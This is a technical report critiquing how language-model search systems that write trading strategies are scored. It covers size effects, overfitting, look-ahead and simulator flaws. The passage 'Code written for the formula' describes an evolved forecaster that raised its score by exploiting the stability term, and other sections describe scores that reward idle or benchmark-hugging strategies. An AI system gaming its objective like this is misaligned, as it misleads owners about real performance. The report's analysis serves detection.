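The published multiple for Run 3 is 2.5, but it can't be checked because the paper doesn't give that run's drawdown in dollars. The other three published multiples are 16% to 41% higher than those calculated from the printed totals. Even so, all three runs still improve on the baseline by a wide margin.

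One possible explanation is that the published Calmar ratios use profit before market impact. For Run 5 and the baseline, where impact costs are available, adding them back to profit gives the published multiple of 2.1. If the ratios were calculated this way, the comparison leaves out the cost that should penalise larger trades.

The Sharpe ratios may also exclude impact. If they do, scaling would leave them unchanged, and 4.81 would be the right benchmark for Run 1 after all. However, Kvasiuk and colleagues estimate the baseline's volatility by dividing its impact-adjusted PnL by its Sharpe ratio, which makes sense only if the ratio is after impact. A paper that reports Sharpe ratios should state which profit figure each one uses.

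The Calmar ratio also adds less independent evidence than it seems to. According to Bermin and Holm's formula, raising the Sharpe ratio from 3.82 to 5.65 over the 283-day test period should by itself multiply the Calmar ratio by about 1.8, which matches Run 5's printed totals. The Calmar gain is therefore reassuring mainly because it reveals no unusual losses.

### The baseline at its best size

A size-matched baseline becomes too easy to beat when k is very large. The baseline's 2024 profit would have peaked at about 17 times its original size and fallen to zero at 38 times, where any profitable strategy would have beaten it. Run 2 traded 20.5 times the baseline's volume, which is already past the peak.

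A harder benchmark to beat is the most the baseline could have earned at any position size. *Factor Models for Alpha Streams* (2014) uses "capacity" for the amount of investment at which a portfolio's profit peaks. With MadEvolve's impact charge, the baseline's profit peaks at about $552,000 in 2024 and $427,000 in the test period. These figures were also calculated for this report and are not published results.

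| Strategy | 2024 PnL ÷ best-size baseline | Test PnL ÷ best-size baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| Run 2 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Run 3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Run 5 | 3.4 | 1.7 |

Run 1 falls short of the benchmark in both periods, and Run 3 only narrowly beats it in the test period. The test benchmark is slightly too strict because it uses the position size that turned out best in that period. Choosing the best size on 2024 data would have earned about $399,000 in the test period, still well above Run 1's $271,000.

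The main objection to this benchmark is that the $200,000 position cap rules it out. At 17 times its original size, the baseline would call for positions above the cap whenever its forecast was moderately strong. The size-matched figures have the same problem, though it is milder for Run 1 than for Runs 2 and 5.

The parameter search with Optuna gives a more realistic comparison because it kept the cap while raising the baseline's sizing factor about fivefold and tuning seven other settings. The tuned baseline earned $225,000 in 2024 and $103,000 in the test period, with Sharpe ratios of 8.56 and 4.15. In the test period, all four runs earned at least 2.6 times as much as the tuned baseline and had higher Sharpe ratios. In 2024, however, the tuned baseline had a higher Sharpe ratio than Runs 1, 2 and 3, which means that much of their apparent improvement in that year's ratio could be achieved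 without any new code.

Whether the new strategies obeyed the cap themselves is a question for the fifth check.

### Reading the code

A reader should look first for constants that only make trades larger, such as a multiplier on the target position. Run 1's winner has a multiplier of 2.46. Rerunning the backtest with it set to 1 would show how much profit depends on it. The volume ratio of 6.6 is much higher than 2.46, so the strategy must also trade more often or respond to its signals more strongly.

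Other parts of the code do things that multiplying position sizes could not. Run 1's winner tracks whether a signal is building or fading and moves towards its target in steps, with larger steps for stronger signals. Run 2's winner searches for the limit price that best balances expected profit, the chance of a fill and the risk that the price will move against it. Run 3's winner discounts a forecast if the price has already made the predicted move. Kvasiuk and colleagues cite such features as a further sign that the gains come from more than position sizing.

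A strategy with new logic isn't just a scaled copy of the baseline, but the new logic may not add any profit. A search can add an elaborate rule that contributes nothing while a larger position multiplier produces the profit. Kvasiuk and colleagues describe the features but don't report what happens when each one is removed. Removing them one at a time, while keeping traded volume about the same, would show how much profit each one adds.

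The reader should also check whether the search could change the size limits. In the paper's skeleton code, the line that applies the $200,000 cap is inside the block that Run 1 could rewrite. Run 2 could not edit that block, but its code sets the final order size after the cap has been applied to the target. Its winner multiplies that size by 1.28 and several other factors. The only limit outside the editable code is $100,000 per order.

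Run 3's winner still stays within the cap and stops adding to a position once it reaches 98% of the cap. Run 2's maximum drawdown in 2024 was $146,000, or 73% of the $200,000 cap. Repeated losses could produce a drawdown that large without any position exceeding the cap, but it is a good reason to check the largest position the strategy held. If a new strategy exceeded the cap, the owner can't use the cap to dismiss the best-size baseline.

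### The strategy from the Claude Code search

Kvasiuk and colleagues apply their sizing checks to the four profit-driven runs but not to their separate search with Claude Code. That search made 200 attempts to improve the baseline's trading rules without changing the forecaster. Its best strategy raised test profit from $47,000 to $340,000, and they describe its performance as comparable to MadEvolve's.

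| Test period | Baseline | Claude Code strategy | Baseline scaled to the same volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traded volume | $240 million | $2,230 million | $2,230 million |
| PnL | $46,800 | $340,300 | $293,200 |
| Sharpe ratio | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.6 |
| PnL ÷ maximum drawdown | 5.7 | 4.3 | 3.8 at most |

The last column and the drawdown ratios are this report's own calculations. The final figure is an upper limit because it excludes any extra impact costs during the drawdown.

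Profit rose more than sevenfold while both risk-adjusted ratios fell, but the strategy is somewhat better than the scaled baseline on all three measures. Scaling alone would have produced about 84% of the additional profit, and the other 16% is improvement. Someone who compared the ratios with the original baseline's instead might wrongly conclude that the strategy got worse and that larger positions hid this.

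Even that improvement disappears under a different benchmark. The best-size baseline would have earned $427,000 in the test period, 25% more than the Claude Code strategy. The tuned baseline earned less, $103,000, but had a higher Sharpe ratio and a higher ratio of profit to drawdown. An owner who can borrow cheaply and isn't bound by the cap might therefore prefer the tuned baseline.

Another run of the Claude Code search, with the same number of attempts and a slightly different prompt, raised test profit by only 44%. A single successful run is therefore weak evidence of how well the method usually works.

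### Better forecasts with a much larger drawdown

Run 4 evolved the price forecaster, expanding its inputs from three to 77. In the test period, the average daily rank correlation between its forecasts and actual returns rose from 0.059 to 0.099. But test profit fell from $47,000 to $28,000 when Kvasiuk and colleagues put the new forecaster into the otherwise unchanged baseline. They attribute the fall to settings that suited the old forecasts, because a typical new forecast was nearly five times as large. They then used Optuna to tune the same eight settings for each forecaster.

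The Claude Code search also produced a forecaster, which they tuned in the same way. The bottom row is new arithmetic.

| Test period, after tuning | Original forecaster | Run 4 forecaster | Claude Code forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| PnL | $103,100 | $160,000 | $235,400 |
| Sharpe ratio | 4.15 | 4.15 | 5.27 |
| Maximum drawdown | $16,800 | $87,900 | $20,100 |
| PnL ÷ maximum drawdown | 6.1 | 1.8 | 11.7 |

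The Run 4 forecaster made an extra $57,000, which Kvasiuk and colleagues call "the economically relevant comparison". Its Sharpe ratio equalled the tuned baseline's, so volatility must have risen by 55%, as much as profit did. Apart from the additional impact and the cap, multiplying the tuned baseline's positions by 1.55 would have given an owner roughly the same profit and volatility. The paper doesn't print traded volumes for the tuned strategies, so the ratio of their volatilities is used here as a proxy for k.

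The Run 4 version looks worse than a scaled-up baseline when judged by drawdown. Multiplying the baseline's positions by 1.55 would have raised its maximum drawdown to about $26,000, whereas the Run 4 version's was $88,000. Bermin and Holm's formula gives an expected drawdown of about $23,000 for a strategy with the Run 4 version's profit and Sharpe ratio. Under their assumptions, the chance of a drawdown of $88,000 or more is about one in 90,000.

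Its profits therefore can't have behaved like a steady random walk. Either a few losses were very large or many losses came in a row. The Sharpe ratio ignores the order of profits and losses, so it can stay the same when losses bunch together. Goldberg and Mahmoud show that drawdown is sensitive to this bunching. The same formula predicts $15,000 for the tuned baseline, close to the actual $16,800.

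One possible cause is a difference in the tuned settings. The baseline shrinks its target as its position grows, and Optuna set the strength of this brake to 0.43 for the original forecaster but only 0.07 for the Run 4 version. The weaker brake looked harmless on 2024 data, where the drawdown was $14,000 and the profit was $731,000. Rerunning the test period with the brake restored would show whether the weaker brake was the cause.

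The Claude Code forecaster did much better on the same checks. Its profit was 128% higher than the tuned baseline's, its Sharpe ratio was also higher, and its drawdown was only 20% larger. Larger positions alone can't explain that combination. Of the two new forecasters, only this one shows clear evidence of a gain beyond scaling.

### Reading the results together

Every row of the table except the last assumes that the new strategy trades more than the original. "Original" means the baseline at its actual size.

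| PnL against size-matched baseline | Sharpe ratio | Calmar ratio | Likely explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About equal | Falls to the size-matched level | Falls similarly | Larger positions only | The baseline with every order multiplied |
| Higher | Above the original | Above the original | A better strategy, at least in this simulator | Runs 2, 3 and 5 |
| Higher | About the same as the original | Same or higher | An improvement that made up for the extra impact; compare with the best-size baseline | Run 1 in 2024 |
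| Slightly higher | Between the size-matched level and the original | Also in between | Mostly larger positions, with a small improvement | Claude Code strategy |
| Higher or unknown | Same as the original | Far below the original | Large or clustered losses that volatility doesn't reveal; find the losing days before using the strategy | Run 4 forecaster after tuning |
| Higher, with lower volume | Above the original | Above the original | More selective trading; test whether the owner can scale it up | The made-up selective strategy, if it trades less than the busy one |

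## Other ways to raise the score, and the tests that catch them

The five size checks compare two strategies in the same simulator over the same dates. They can't reveal a loss that hasn't happened yet or a trade that no real exchange would have filled, so a strategy can pass all five and still lose money.

### Steady gains that hide a crash

Selling options is the classic way to raise a Sharpe ratio without skill. A put option lets its buyer sell an asset at a fixed price, and a call option lets its buyer buy one at a fixed price. The seller collects a fee now and pays out only if the price moves far enough. Selling puts well below the market price is like selling insurance against a crash. The seller earns a small income most months and occasionally takes an enormous loss.

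In *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002) calculated how much a manager could raise the Sharpe ratio by selling options. Their example is a stock index with an expected return of 15%, a volatility of 15% and a risk-free rate of 5%, which gives an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.631. Selling 0.84 calls for each share held, at a strike price 1% above the current index level, raises the ratio to 0.731. Selling 0.77 calls with a strike 12% above that level and 2.58 puts with a strike 12% below it raises the ratio to 0.743. No combination of options can raise it above 0.748. The options are all fairly priced, so these increases require no skill. But once the index has fallen by more than 12%, the second portfolio loses about 3.6 percentage points for each further point the index falls.

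Goetzmann and colleagues also describe Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund that boasted of the industry's highest Sharpe ratio in 1998. Part of that ratio appears to have come from selling puts on US stock indices. The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million in the fund.

A program that trades only Bitcoin can build a similar record without options by buying more whenever a position loses money. Most positions then recover and close at a small profit, but eventually one doesn't recover, and the extra purchases make its loss larger. Maillard (2017), in *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk*, observes that manipulation generally works this way, through risks that don't show up in the variance.

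A strategy can also raise its ratio by resizing its positions in response to its own record. If the record so far has a positive average, Goetzmann and colleagues show that the Sharpe ratio over the whole period is highest when:

future average return = past average return × (1 + 1 ÷ past Sharpe²) ÷ (1 + 1 ÷ future Sharpe²)

Suppose a strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 but, 40% of the way through the scoring period, has averaged only 2% a year above the risk-free rate at a volatility of 15%. To maximize its ratio for the whole period, it should now take enough leverage to aim for 30% a year above the risk-free rate, at a volatility of about 50%. Its ratio for the period would then be 0.45, compared with 0.40 if it kept its leverage unchanged, because the larger later returns outweigh the weak early ones. After an early loss, the best response is as much leverage as possible. To test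 for this, the owner can start the same backtest in several different months and check that the position on a given date does not depend on when the scoring began.

Ingersoll and Welch (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, written with Goetzmann and Matthew Spiegel, show that such gaming has a substantial effect on popular measures even when trading costs are high. They propose a measure that resists it, based on the average of a power function of returns. With a risk-free rate of zero, it is:

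score = ln(average of (1 + r)^(1 − a)) ÷ ((1 − a) × length of one period in years)

Here r is the return in each period and a measures how much the owner dislikes risk. The score is the steady yearly return that the owner would like as much as the strategy's actual returns. Each period enters the average separately, so resizing positions to offset a bad record no longer raises the score. The next table compares two made-up strategies using a = 3.

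| | Crash seller | Ordinary strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly returns | +2% in 99 months out of 100, −60% in the other | +6% or −4%, equally often |
| Average monthly return | 1.38% | 1.00% |
| Yearly Sharpe ratio | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Manipulation-proof score | −8.4% a year | +7.5% a year |

The Sharpe ratio favours the crash seller. The manipulation-proof score rejects it, but only if the record includes a crash. Three years of the crash seller's returns have a 70% chance of containing none, in which case its manipulation-proof score is +24% a year. In *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data*, Rácz describes a related warning sign, the doubt ratio, which estimates how much risk aversion a record implies and is extreme when the record is suspiciously smooth.

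The owner therefore has to test the strategy against a crash that the data doesn't contain. One way is to calculate the loss from a sudden 20% move against the largest position the strategy ever held. If MadEvolve's baseline held its maximum of $200,000, it would lose $40,000, most of the $47,000 it made in the whole test period.

### Returns that look too smooth

Measured volatility can also be too low because the simulator records losses late. When an asset rarely trades, many simulators carry its last price forward. If a portfolio holds many such assets, a market fall enters its record over several days or months instead of all at once. Each recorded loss is smaller, so the standard deviation shrinks while the average stays the same.

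Smoothed returns leave a trace, because each one resembles the one before. Benhamou, Saltiel and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Sharpe ratio*, study how this affects the usual rule of multiplying by the square root of the number of periods in a year. If neighbouring returns have a correlation of c, and the correlation fades geometrically over longer gaps, their formula implies that the rule multiplies the true yearly ratio by:

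√(1 + (2c ÷ (1 − c)) × (1 − (1 − c^q) ÷ (q × (1 − c))))

where q is the number of periods in a year. With monthly data and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.32, so a reported Sharpe ratio of 2.0 should be about 1.5. A quicker check is to compute the yearly ratio from daily, monthly and quarterly returns. If it falls steadily as the periods get longer, the returns are probably smoothed. This is a minor concern for MadEvolve, since Bitcoin trades every minute.

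### Trades that no exchange would have filled

A more serious concern is that MadEvolve's simulator fills an order in full, at the limit price, as soon as the market passes that price. The largest order, $100,000, is about 7% of what the market trades in an average minute at the assumed daily volume.

On a real exchange, a limit order waits behind earlier orders at the same price. If the price dips just below a buyer's limit and bounces, orders at the back of the queue may get little or nothing, even though buying would have paid off. If the price falls through the limit, every buyer gets a full order of something that is losing value. Real fills are therefore worse than average. The simulator has a setting for partial fills, but it shrinks good and bad trades alike, so it would not reproduce this problem.

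MadEvolve merges prices from several exchanges, which can also create false profits. If Bitcoin stays at $99,970 on one exchange and $100,030 on another, the price in the combined data seems to jump back and forth by $60. A simulated strategy can buy at $99,980 and sell at $100,020, making $10 per Bitcoin after $30 in fees. A trader with an account on only one of the exchanges could make one of those trades but not both. A forecaster fitted to these data would also learn that jumps tend to reverse, which wouldn't help it predict prices on either exchange.

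The parameter search with Optuna may have found some of these ways to raise the score. For the original forecaster, it moved limit orders to 0.18% away from the mid price (halfway between the best offers to buy and sell), 18 times the default distance. An order that far away fills only after a sudden jump, and in pooled data one stray trade on one exchange is enough to fill it. For the Run 4 forecaster, the search moved orders to within 0.0001% of the mid price, the smallest distance allowed. Kvasiuk and colleagues think that the new signal was stronger and faded quickly, so quick fills were worth more. That may be right, but orders this close to the mid price also benefit most from a simulator with no queue.

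A later test period doesn't help here, because the simulator makes the same errors in both periods. Kvasiuk and colleagues acknowledge this. The owner can instead rerun the winner on prices from a single exchange, and fill orders only when the price passes the limit by some margin. The owner can also calculate how much worse the fills could be before the profit disappears. In the test period, Run 5 made 2.0 cents per $100 traded. If its average fill were worse by one cent per $100, or $10 on a Bitcoin priced at $100,000, its profit would fall from $724,000 to about $364,000. If the average fill were worse by two cents per $100, almost no profit would remain.

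### Strategies that use the future

Look-ahead means that a backtest uses information a trader would not have had at the time. It can come from the choice of stocks as well as from the code. Quantopian was a website where members of the public wrote and tested trading strategies, and *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) studied those strategies. In a forum discussion of the paper, the winner of the site's first contest said he had chosen his stocks by searching the web for lists of the best performers over the backtest period. His strategy also did very well in the month of live scoring, but its performance then collapsed.

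Gencay deliberately planted a much cruder leak to find out whether statistical tests would catch it. He gave one strategy the next day's stock returns and ran it on 453 large US stocks. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 on the 2017–2021 data, which he used to choose strategies, and 51.5 on the 2022–2025 data, which he held back. It also scored a perfect 1.00 on the deflated Sharpe ratio, which corrects for lucky winners. Such corrections assume that every backtest is free of leaks, and holding back data doesn't help if the strategy is given future returns there as well.

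A ratio of 35 is suspicious. Goetzmann and colleagues imagined stock analysts who always knew which half of the firms in their industry would do better over the coming year. A fund that spread its money across all these analysts from 1981 to 1999 would have had a Sharpe ratio of only 4.26. Fast trading can reach higher ratios because it makes many more bets, so 4.26 is only a rough guide. Small leaks are harder to notice because they can produce a believable ratio of 1.5.

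Gencay's own system prevents look-ahead by having the language model assemble strategies from a fixed menu of signals instead of writing code. None of the signals uses later data, and the simulator acts on each one a day later. MadEvolve's models do write code, and in Runs 4 and 5 the function they edit receives the whole price table. One line that shifts a column the wrong way would give the forecaster the next price. The best forecasters explain less than 1.1% of the variation in returns, so they can't contain a leak that blatant.

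A simple test catches most leaks in code by computing the signal for some minute twice, once from the full table and once with all later data deleted. If the two values differ, the code uses future data. The test can't detect leaks from a language model's training data, which may include news about the test period. Only prices from after the model's training avoid this leak.

### Correcting for the number of attempts

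The best of many honest backtests is still partly lucky. The deflated Sharpe ratio, which David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado introduced in 2014, corrects for this by raising the bar as the search gets longer. The bar is the ratio that the best of N worthless candidates would be expected to reach:

bar = v × [0.423 × z(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 × z(1 − 1/(2.718 × N))]

Here v is the standard deviation of the candidates' Sharpe ratios, and z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. Then, if Φ(x) is the probability that such a variable stays below x:

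deflated Sharpe ratio ≈ Φ((observed ratio − bar) × √years)

Despite its name, the result is a probability. The full formula also adjusts for lopsided returns and for extreme ones.

In Gencay's main experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 proposed 100 strategies for the same US stocks. The best had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 over five years, compared with 1.15 for holding all the stocks. He recorded 102 trials, for which the bracket in the formula is 2.54. The published bar of 1.21 implies that v was about 0.48. Multiplying the gap between 1.69 and 1.21 by √5 gives 1.07, which corresponds to a deflated ratio of 0.86. The strategy failed because Gencay requires 0.95.

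If this had been the only strategy anyone tried, the bar would have been zero and the result above 0.999. If it had been the best of 10,000 with the same spread, the bar would have been 1.84 and the result 0.37. The owner therefore has to record every candidate, including the ones the search threw away.

| Strategy | Sharpe ratio, 2017–2021 | Deflated ratio | Sharpe ratio, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
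| Planted leak | 34.7 | 1.00 | 51.5 |
| Best from GPT-4.1 | 1.69 | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Best from Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.44 | 0.18 | −0.33 |

GPT-4.1's best strategy earned 4.7% in total over the four later years, while holding the stocks earned 40.8%. Gencay also repeated a shorter search five times. All five winning strategies earned between 26% and 33% in the later period, but their deflated Sharpe ratios were only 0.15 to 0.29. None of the strategies the models found passed his tests.

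That doesn't prove they were all worthless. Gencay calculates that a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about eleven years of new data to be clearly distinguishable from luck, and he had four years of it for stocks. But making money on new data proves little by itself, because in another of his experiments a portfolio with random weights gained 23% over nine years.

He also estimated the probability of backtest overfitting. This method cuts the selection data into 16 blocks, picks the best candidate on each possible set of eight, and counts how often it lands in the bottom half on the other eight. The probability was 80% in a search over 39 exchange-traded funds, and the winner's Sharpe ratio fell from 0.37 to −0.23 on later data. It was only 1% in GPT-4.1's stock search, but that winner collapsed too. The figure was low because the strategy had stayed ahead of the other candidates,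 most of which were losing money, so an owner who runs only this test can be badly misled.

Wiecki and colleagues compared the backtests of 888 strategies written by Quantopian users with the strategies' performance over at least six months of later data. Backtest Sharpe ratios explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later Sharpe ratios. The more backtests a user had run, the further the strategy's later performance fell short of its backtest.

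Part of that result is noise. Over eight or nine months, chance moves a yearly Sharpe ratio by about 1.2 in either direction, so even a perfect measure of skill would have predicted the later ratios poorly. LeCompte, in *In-sample vs. Out-of-sample Performance of 888 Trading Strategies*, adds that the study covers essentially one calm bull market and that many of the users may have been unsophisticated. He also reports that risk was much easier to predict than return. Backtest volatility explained 67% of the variation in later volatility, and backtest maximum drawdown explained 34% of the variation in later maximum drawdown. Yearly returns in the backtest had a slightly negative relationship with later returns. An improvement in the Sharpe ratio is therefore more likely to last if the search achieved it by cutting volatility than by finding more profit.

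Combining several tests into one grade doesn't solve the problem either. Santoni, Jouanne and Scullin (2026), in *Equity Strategy Backtesting*, combined the deflated Sharpe ratio with four other checks. In artificial markets, where they knew which strategies had real skill, the grade separated skill from luck almost perfectly, but hardly better than the deflated ratio alone. On new data from real markets, the grade had no significant relationship with later results, though they note that few of those strategies had any edge left to find. Passing such tests is a reason not to discard a strategy yet, but it is weak evidence of future profit.

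### MadEvolve's luck test

Kvasiuk and colleagues designed their own test for luck and applied it to Run 5. They imagine a search that finds no real improvement, so each candidate's 2024 profit is the baseline's $82,600 plus random noise. They estimate the standard deviation of the noise by dividing the baseline's profit by its Sharpe ratio, which gives $17,200. The best of 335 such candidates should earn at most about $141,000 on average. Run 5 earned $1,855,000, which is 103 standard deviations above the baseline. They conclude that there is essentially no chance this was luck.

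A larger strategy will pass this test even if it isn't better, because $17,200 is the noise of a small strategy. Run 5 traded 14.6 times as much, and dividing its profit by its Sharpe ratio gives noise of about $210,000. Run 5's size-matched baseline, with an estimated profit of $544,000, would score 27 standard deviations.

Sharpe ratios allow a fairer version of the test, because the standard deviation of an annual ratio measured over one year is about one, whatever the size of the strategy. The following figures are this report's own calculations. Run 5's ratio rose from 4.81 to 8.85 in 2024, a gain of 4.0 standard deviations. By Kvasiuk and colleagues' formula, √(2 × ln 335), the average gain from luck alone should be at most 3.4 standard deviations. The run actually scored 743 candidates, which raises that limit to 3.6, so Run 5 still passes by a small margin.

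| Run | Gain in 2024 | Luck ceiling for all candidates | Gain in test period | Test gain over size-matched baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 3.1 |

All gains are in standard deviations, and the test gains allow for the shorter period. The ceiling doesn't apply to the test period, because the search didn't use those data to choose its winners. A gain of 1.6 would turn up by luck about one time in 19. The calculation treats the baseline's ratio as exact. Allowing for luck in the baseline too would shrink Run 5's test gain to about 1.1 if the two strategies' luck were unrelated. But they trade the same asset over the same months, so the right figure is probably between 1.1 and 1.6.

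The last column, which uses the size-matched Sharpe ratios calculated earlier, is more favorable to MadEvolve. By that measure, luck is an unlikely explanation for Runs 2 and 5. But the results in this column depend on the impact model and, for Runs 1 to 3, also on assumed test volumes.

Run 5's test ratio is five standard deviations above zero, which is far too high to be luck, so the simulated profits themselves are still not in doubt. It remains uncertain how much better Run 5 is than the baseline, and whether any of the profit would exist outside the simulator.

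Kvasiuk and colleagues' main argument is that the gains carried over to the test period. In Run 5, the leading candidate's test profit rose from $47,000 to $724,000 over the search, with a brief dip below zero. They say that overfitting would have left it flat or falling. But the baseline already made money in the test period, so larger positions alone would also have raised test profit, at least until impact costs offset the added gains.

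The test data may also have been used before the final test. Kvasiuk and colleagues limited each candidate to about 15 to 20 adjustable numbers after early trial runs did well on the validation data but failed on later data. The limit is sensible, but if those runs used the same 2025 prices as the final test, the test period had already helped shape the search. One of the Quantopian researchers recommends setting aside the latest six months of data, running the strategy on them once at the end, and dropping the idea if it fails.

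### Code written for the formula

Run 4, the search for a better forecaster, shows how a search can work on the wording of its score. The run ranked candidates by three measures of forecast quality. The first is R², the share of the variation in returns that the forecast explains. The others are the average daily rank correlation between forecasts and returns, and a stability term, which divides that average by the standard deviation of the daily correlations:

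score = 0.4 × R² + 0.3 × average correlation + 0.3 × stability ÷ 5

The weights look balanced, but the three quantities have very different sizes. The printed results show how much each contributed.

| Part of the score | Baseline | Run 4 winner | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.001 | 0.002 | 2% |
| Average correlation | 0.022 | 0.033 | 25% |
| Stability | 0.062 | 0.094 | 73% |

R² has the largest weight but hardly affects the score. A candidate can gain far more by making its good and bad days more alike. To do this, the winning code clips every input to the forecast at five standard deviations, so that a few extreme minutes can't make one day's correlation very different from the next. According to a comment in the code, this is to "stabilize ICIR", the name for the stability term. The edited run report concludes that the language model had evidently identified this term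 as the one limiting the score.

Clipping extreme values is ordinary practice, and it may well have improved the forecasts. All three measures also rose in the test period, so the winner didn't just exploit quirks of the 2024 data. But the new forecaster at first lowered the baseline's test profit, and a steadier daily correlation doesn't itself make the owner money. The owner could measure the clipping's effect on profit by removing it, retuning the strategy and comparing the results. An owner can also keep one measure out of the formula and check whether it improves along with the score. Comments about the score instead of the market hint at where to look.

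The clipping may also leak a little future data into earlier minutes. According to the run report, it applies "globally". If the code computes the standard deviation from the whole column, the limit for a minute in January depends on prices in December. The effect is probably tiny, but the deletion test would detect it.

### Profits that come from harming the market

A strategy can also make real money in ways its owner should not want. In spoofing, a trader places orders intending to cancel them before they fill, so that others see false demand and move the price. US law has explicitly banned this since 2010. Neither a profit objective nor a Sharpe ratio distinguishes such income from any other.

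MadEvolve's search could hardly have learned to spoof, because its simulator replays old prices and no other trader reacts to an unfilled order. The risk is greater when a program learns in a live market or in a simulator where other traders respond. Programs can also learn to cooperate without anyone telling them to. The economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated markets in which trading programs learned independently by trial and error. The programs often learned to trade less aggressively against each other, which kept their profits above the competitive level and made prices less informative.

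Penalties in the score are a weak defence, since a large enough profit can outweigh them. Putting limits on orders in code that the search can't edit is safer, as MadEvolve does with its maximum order size. The owner can then rerun the winning strategy without the orders it cancelled. Those orders never traded, so if the profit drops without them, the strategy was making money from other traders' reactions to them. A high cancellation rate alone doesn't prove this, because a strategy like MadEvolve's routinely replaces its unfilled order every minute.

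## Scores that combine profit, risk and activity

*QuantaAlpha* (2026) reports that its search system produced a signal that beat its benchmark by 7.8% a year, compared with 5.2% for the baseline signal. The new signal also had a larger maximum drawdown, 11.4% compared with 7.3%. Its information ratio, which is the average margin over a benchmark divided by the standard deviation of that margin, was 0.963, compared with 0.973 for the baseline. The new signal is therefore better by profit, but slightly worse by information ratio and by profit divided by maximum drawdown.

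Many designers avoid choosing between such measures by combining several into one score. The score then sets the trade-offs between them, such as how much extra drawdown a higher Sharpe ratio can offset. A search will apply those trade-offs even if the designer never meant to set them.

### Adding measures together

Yun, Lee and Jeon (2025), in *QuantEvolve*, describe a language-model search that they ran on six large US stocks and two stock-index futures. It ranks strategies by a plain sum:

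score = Sharpe ratio + information ratio + maximum drawdown

Drawdown is counted as a negative fraction, so a 30% fall is −0.30. Yun and colleagues weighted the three parts equally to avoid overemphasising any of them, but some parts vary much more than others. The scores below are sums of the paper's published test results for stocks.

| Strategy | Sharpe ratio | Information ratio | Maximum drawdown | Score | Score without drawdown |
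|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved, generation 150 | 1.52 | 0.69 | 32% | 1.89 | 2.21 |
| Evolved, generation 100 | 1.11 | 0.87 | 32% | 1.66 | 1.98 |
| Equal amounts in all six stocks | 1.07 | 0.80 | 36% | 1.51 | 1.87 |
| Moving-average rule | 1.10 | 0.75 | 39% | 1.46 | 1.85 |
| Less money in volatile stocks | 1.22 | 0.44 | 29% | 1.37 | 1.66 |
| Evolved, generation 50 | 1.07 | 0.49 | 34% | 1.22 | 1.56 |
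| Relative strength rule | 1.03 | 0.39 | 37% | 1.05 | 1.42 |
| Starting strategy | 0.99 | 0.03 | 35% | 0.67 | 1.02 |

Both score columns give the same order, so drawdown had no effect on this ranking. Drawdown ranges over only 0.10, while the information ratio ranges over 0.84. Candidates may have varied more during the search, but a Sharpe ratio 0.1 higher would still offset ten more percentage points of drawdown. Dividing each part of the score by its usual spread among candidates would bring the weights closer to equal.

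The information ratio is also easy to exploit. If a strategy copies the benchmark almost exactly and beats it by 0.1% a year, with a standard deviation of 0.05% in the excess return, its information ratio is 2. With the benchmark's Sharpe ratio of 0.99 and drawdown of 33%, its combined score is 2.66, higher than anything in the table, although it earns almost nothing more than the benchmark.

Adding more measures to a score can make its weights harder to see. In the forum thread *optimizing an algo to maximize contest score*, a participant in Quantopian's contest lists return, volatility, stability of return, the Sharpe ratio and drawdown among the measures used. The participant adds that stability is very similar to volatility and that the Sharpe ratio is based on both return and volatility. A score that includes all of these therefore counts volatility about three times.

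AlgoEvolve's score mixes return with breadth:

score = 0.7 × total return + 0.3 × consistency

Consistency is the share of assets on which the strategy beats the median market performance. The effect of the weights depends on the unit of return. With five stocks, beating the market on one more of them adds 0.06 to the score. To gain as much from return, a strategy needs 8.6 more percentage points if a 5% return counts as 0.05, but less than a tenth of a point if it counts as 5.

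Sharma and Shroff adopted this score partly to avoid the idle strategies described earlier, but it can reward idleness when prices fall. If the median stock loses money, a strategy that never trades beats it on every asset and scores 0.3. A strategy that earns 5% (entered as 0.05) and beats the market on half its stocks scores only 0.185. Consistency also doesn't measure the size of wins and losses, so four tiny wins and one disastrous loss still count as 80%.

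### Multiplying measures

WorldQuant BRAIN is a platform that tests and grades formulas for picking stocks. *WorldQuant Introduction*, a set of notes on the platform, gives its main score as:

fitness = Sharpe ratio × √(|yearly return| ÷ max(daily turnover, 12.5%))

*AgonAlpha* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model search run on this platform. The scores of the five strategies it features all match the formula to two decimal places.

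Return divided by turnover is proportional to profit per dollar traded, so the formula favours strategies with a wide margin over trading costs. This helps protect against a simulator that underestimates costs. But the score can also rise when a strategy drops profitable trades that earn less than average per dollar.

The threshold model from earlier shows how strong this effect is. Without costs, and with turnover above the floor, fitness is proportional to φ(θ)^1.5 ÷ Q(θ). Setting its derivative to zero gives:

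φ(θ) ÷ Q(θ) = 1.5θ

The peak is at θ = 1.03, where the strategy trades on 30% of days and earns about $1,180 a year. Under the Sharpe ratio alone, it trades on 54% of days and earns $1,669. If trading is free, the turnover term makes under-trading worse. If each traded day really costs $5, the result is close to that of the after-cost Sharpe ratio, which peaked at θ = 1.02.

BRAIN's returns seem to exclude trading costs. When Ye and colleagues' search ends with a losing formula, it reverses every position and computes the new results exactly, without another simulation. That works only if trading is free, because costs would reduce the profit of both the original and the reversed positions. The turnover term would then be the only part of the fitness function that penalizes trading.

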